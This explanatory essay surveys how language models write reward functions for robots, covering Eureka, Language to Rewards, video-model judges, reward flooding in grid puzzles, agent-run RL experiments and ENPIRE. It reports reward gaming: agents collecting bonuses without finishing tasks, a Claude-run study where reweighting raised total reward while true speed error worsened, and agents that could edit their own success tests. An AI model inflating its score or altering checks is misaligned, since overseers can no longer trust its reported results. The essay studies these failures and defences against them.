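Turning a person's request into robot movement can go wrong at two steps. The language model may write a reward that doesn't match the request, which researchers call reward misspecification. Or the reward may be right, but the optimizer fails to find movements that score well on it. The moonwalk had trouble at both steps. GPT-4 first wrote a reward that made the feet swing the wrong way, and the corrected reward worked only because the simulated motors were unrealistically strong.

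Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, use a definition of reward design that covers both points. The designer looks for the reward function R that makes

F( A(R) )

as large as possible. A is the optimizer, which turns a reward into behaviour. F is the fitness function, which scores that behaviour by what the person really wanted. A reward is misspecified if behaviour can score well on R and badly on F. But the best R also depends on A. With a planner that looked further ahead, the drawer reward might have worked without a term for the palm.

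### What a fixed menu gains and costs

Yu and colleagues limited misspecification by restricting what GPT-4 could write. Every term is a penalty, so the robot can't accumulate reward by repeating an action. Most mistakes are a wrong number or a missing term, which a user can often fix with one sentence, as in the moonwalk example. Someone who knows a little code can also read the targets before the robot moves.

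The drawback of using a fixed set of reward terms is that GPT-4 can't write rewards outside it, including most rewards that change over time. The Motion Descriptor's template has no option for marking a request that doesn't fit, so GPT-4 presumably fills in the closest available option, and the user discovers the mismatch by watching the robot.

### Eureka: GPT-4 writes the whole formula

Eureka appeared in October 2023, four months after the first version of Language to Rewards, and did away with the menu. Its prompt contains the task in words and the source code that defines the simulated robot and its surroundings, without any existing reward. GPT-4 answers with a complete reward function in Python. Many first attempts are poor or don't run at all, so Eureka searches:

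1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each one that runs, and the fitness function scores the policies.
3. The best reward function goes back into the prompt, with a text summary of how each of its components changed during training.
4. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

Ma and colleagues ran this search five times per task, which makes up to 400 reward functions for each.

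In one example from Eureka, GPT-4 revised the reward for a robot hand that turns an object. It changed a constant in the rotation term, changed the formula for the distance term and added a penalty for spinning too fast. Language to Rewards would have let it change only the numbers that engineers had left open.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83 percent of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot. That figure seems to include ties, since in their detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks from one collection and 15 of 20 from another, or 24 of 29 in total. The expert rewards also left room for improvement. In a survey the paper cites, 89 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said their own rewards were suboptimal. Still, the expert rewards worked, and the benchmarks' designers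 had written them for their own tasks, while GPT-4 wrote Eureka's without a template.

### How much the comparison with Language to Rewards shows

Eureka also beat Language to Rewards, clearly on tasks with many joints, such as those for two dexterous hands. The two were comparable on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. But Ma and colleagues had to rebuild Language to Rewards for their benchmark, and some of the changes helped it while others hurt it.

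The version of Language to Rewards compared with Eureka had one advantage: GPT-4 chose from components of the expert rewards where possible, so it only had to combine good parts. But it got a single round of 16 samples per run, while Eureka got five rounds and could use the results of each to improve the next. It also used reinforcement learning instead of the original system's model predictive control, and nobody watched the robot and corrected the reward, although Yu and colleagues had built their system for that kind of use.

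The result is good evidence that free-form code with a search beats a fixed menu without a search. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the free-form code. A fairer test would have given the menu version the same five rounds of feedback.

Eureka also needs F, the measure of success, written as a program before its search can start. The benchmarks supplied that code for all 29 tasks, but a person who tells a robot to sit like a dog has no such program. Ma and colleagues show that a person's written comments can guide the revisions instead. Each revision still requires a new round of training, whereas MuJoCo MPC acts on a new reward at once.

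### A second model as the judge

Another model that reviews video of the robot can replace a hand-written F. In *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o first laid out the task as a graph, with stages as nodes and the robot's actions as the links between them. It then wrote reward code for the stages that needed reinforcement learning. After training, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can process video, reviewed recordings of the robot, described what went wrong and suggested changes.

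Average success on ten household tasks rose from 42.25 percent with rewards from RoboGen, an earlier system, to 74.5 percent. On four tasks from another benchmark, average success was 93.73 percent. For picking up a cube, success was 28.6 percent with the expert-written reward and 86.2 percent with the evolved one.

The success rate for loading a dishwasher stayed at 10 percent. The simulator placed the furniture at random, often in positions that kept the robot from opening the door fully, and no reward can fix that. In the drawer-opening task, performance fell as training went on, and Yao and colleagues suspect that the video model had misjudged the recordings. A judge that makes mistakes reintroduces misspecification. All 14 tasks were simulated, so how well the method works with real camera footage is unknown.

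### Non-experts as teachers

Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024), many of whom had also worked on Language to Rewards, kept a person as the judge instead. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, they asked non-experts to teach 78 tasks to five types of robot through a chat window. The user typed an instruction, watched the robot in a simulator, typed a correction if needed, and finally marked the session as a success or a failure. Google's PaLM 2 wrote the rewards, and MuJoCo MPC again found the movements.

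The team made two changes to the reward code. First, a single prompt replaced the Motion Descriptor and the Reward Coder. The language model now describes the motion in comments between the lines of code, so it still puts the movement into words before setting the numbers, but a separate form no longer limits what it can describe. Second, the model can write several rewards in a row, each with a condition for when the robot should move on to the next. To pass an object from one arm to the other, it can write one reward for the first arm's part and another for the handover. Standing up and then sitting down therefore no longer has to be split into two instructions. The model still uses the same menu of reward functions, but it can now also set weights.

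The main contribution was a way to fine-tune PaLM 2 on the recorded conversations. The model learned to predict how a whole session would continue, including the user's next messages and whether the session would succeed. When a new user sent a message, the model generated several possible continuations, picked the best and sent only the next piece of code from it to the robot. The method applies model predictive control to a conversation, hence the name.

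Fine-tuning raised success on tasks that were not in the training data by 26.9 percent and cut the average number of corrections from 2.4 to 1.9. It also helped with new robots and functions. One variant had the model treat every user as one of the best teachers, which improved success on unseen tasks by 10.5 percent, although those teachers had covered only 14 percent of the tasks.

The moonwalk left open whether people who had not built the system could correct a reward without reading it. These users did, which largely answers the question. A turn took a median of 56 seconds, most of which they spent watching the robot. The main comparison is between the model before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that people teach better through rewards than through, for example, a good library of primitive skills. The users also judged success themselves, so a lenient user could have counted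 a near miss as a success.

### Bonuses that pile up

Free-form rewards go wrong in ways that a fixed menu rules out. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies this mostly in MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles. In the DoorKey puzzle, an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The puzzle gives a reward only for reaching the goal, so the language model writes bonuses for useful steps along the way.

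Two faults recurred. The first, which the paper calls reward flooding, is a small bonus that the agent can collect forever. One program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle about 5 percent of the time. In the second, the model misreads the interface, mixing up the numbers that stand for actions or using information that the environment doesn't provide.

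To repair such rewards, Wang and colleagues trained an agent briefly on each one and checked the result automatically. For example, if the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20 percent of the time, the system warned the language model that the agent might be collecting bonuses without finishing the puzzle. The model could revise the reward up to three times. The table gives success rates on DoorKey and a second puzzle, KeyCorridor, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the rewards.

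| Reward | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle's own reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One attempt with a basic prompt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised, given only the training results | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised, also given a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised, also given the automatic warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Retrying with only numbers as feedback helped little or not at all. The largest improvement in KeyCorridor came from a fixed list of faults to avoid, which the first prompt could also have included. So Wang and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which the first attempt already had that list and a complete description of the interface. Revision then added much less. Claude Opus 5 rose from 84.2 to 99.9 percent on KeyCorridor, while Haiku fell from 52.1 to 46.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved DoorKey 99.5 percent of the time before any revision. None of the six differences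 was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With ten runs per case and widely scattered results, the test could have missed a real benefit, but much of the improvement that had looked like debugging evidently came from better instructions. The complete description also eliminated the interface errors that the automatic checks could detect.

With the same number of model calls and training episodes, a small Eureka-style search did at least as well as the diagnosis.

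The same study also roughly measures the two points where a request can fail. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five reward functions, with five random starting points each. The choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96 percent of the variation in success in DoorKey, but only 7 percent in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but the contrast is a reason not to assume the puzzle results apply to robot movement. The automatic cheating warning also did harm in Hopper. The task has no finish line, so the success rate was always zero and the system issued the warning in every round. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

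Nine of the 13 test environments were grid worlds, and the other four were standard simulated control tasks. But flooding is a risk wherever a model is allowed to write positive bonuses. Language to Rewards rules it out because its reward formula contains only penalties.

### Agents that run the experiments

By 2026, language models were also starting the training runs, reading the logs and changing the code. In a March case study, *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) let Claude run more than 70 experiments on a simulated quadruped that had to follow speed commands on rough ground. Claude copied four reward terms from public code and tuned the weights rather than inventing new terms. In the best run, the robot's speed differed from the command by 0.263 on average, and about 97 percent of episodes ended without a fall.

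Late in the study, Claude raised the weights for following the speed command. The total reward rose from 153.4 to 174.1, but the speed error also rose, from 0.263 to 0.282. Anyone looking only at the reward would have picked the wrong robot. Khandelwal and Gupta caught this because the speed error doesn't depend on the weights, so it can serve as F. They also stress that a person chose the broad direction of the work.

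*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents control of real two-armed robots, builds that separation into the system. In the first stage, people supply a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, and the agents write a program that distinguishes them. For pushing a pin into a hole, the program combines camera images, the height of the gripper and an estimate of force. For threading a zip tie, it checks two camera views, so that one misleading angle doesn't make a failure count as a success. People review these programs, and then the system freezes them.

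In the second stage, the agents can rewrite almost everything, including the learning algorithm, but not the test of success. This restriction is sensible because an agent that can edit its own test can raise its score without improving the robot.

The agents reached 99 percent success on delicate tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie, with up to eight tries per attempt. Performance in simulation did not reliably predict how hard a task would be on real robots. When hand-coded rules replaced trained policies, all three agents solved a task of pushing a T-shaped block in simulation, but two of them failed it on real robots.

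The reward in ENPIRE is close to all-or-nothing, which experts used to avoid because such rewards give no guidance to a robot that is just starting to learn. The agents can use it because they get guidance in other ways, such as using demonstrations or starting each practice attempt just before the difficult part. If this works more widely, language models may need to write fewer of the dense rewards with many terms that Language to Rewards was built to produce.

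### Models that skip the reward

Yu and colleagues had the language model write rewards instead of robot actions because actions depend on the hardware and are rare in training text. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested that premise on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. GPT-6 Astra looked at camera images and chose where each gripper should go next. Ordinary geometry software then worked out the joint movements, without a trained robot policy. The model succeeded in 22.48 percent of 2,100 attempts, compared with 19.34 percent for DM0.5, the best of 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard.

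GPT-6 Astra's lead is narrow, and it was given written task guides that the other policies did not receive. The lead is also uneven. GPT-6 Astra scored 31 percent on open-ended tasks, where DM0.5 scored 2 percent, but only 4 percent on precise tasks, where DM0.5 scored 17 percent. The ability is also recent, since GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 percent with the same set-up.

Results have improved since. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, from October, connected GPT-6 Astra to the robot through different software, and success at stacking blocks by verbal instruction rose from 40 to 100 percent. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2 percent on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. In the humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, the best model completed 61 of 100 episodes. Each model had just five practice episodes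 per task and could keep only its own notes and code from them.

So the premise no longer holds for slow work with a gripper, though it holds better for fast movement. GPT-6 Astra chose gripper positions, not the twelve joint commands of a quadruped, and it had trouble grasping objects from a moving conveyor belt. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Robots*, also point to the delay and cost of using such large models for control. In the RoboDojo test, the model could be called up to 100 times per attempt. Language to Rewards calls its model twice per instruction, and the optimizer then corrects the robot many times a second without calling the model again.

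Direct control avoids one danger, since there is no written formula for an optimizer to exploit. But the model can still misunderstand the request, and the user has no short list of targets to check before the robot moves. Developers also still need a measure of success to train a robot or to find out whether it succeeded. ENPIRE's agents could choose almost any method of control, but they still needed a fixed program to detect when the pin was in the hole.
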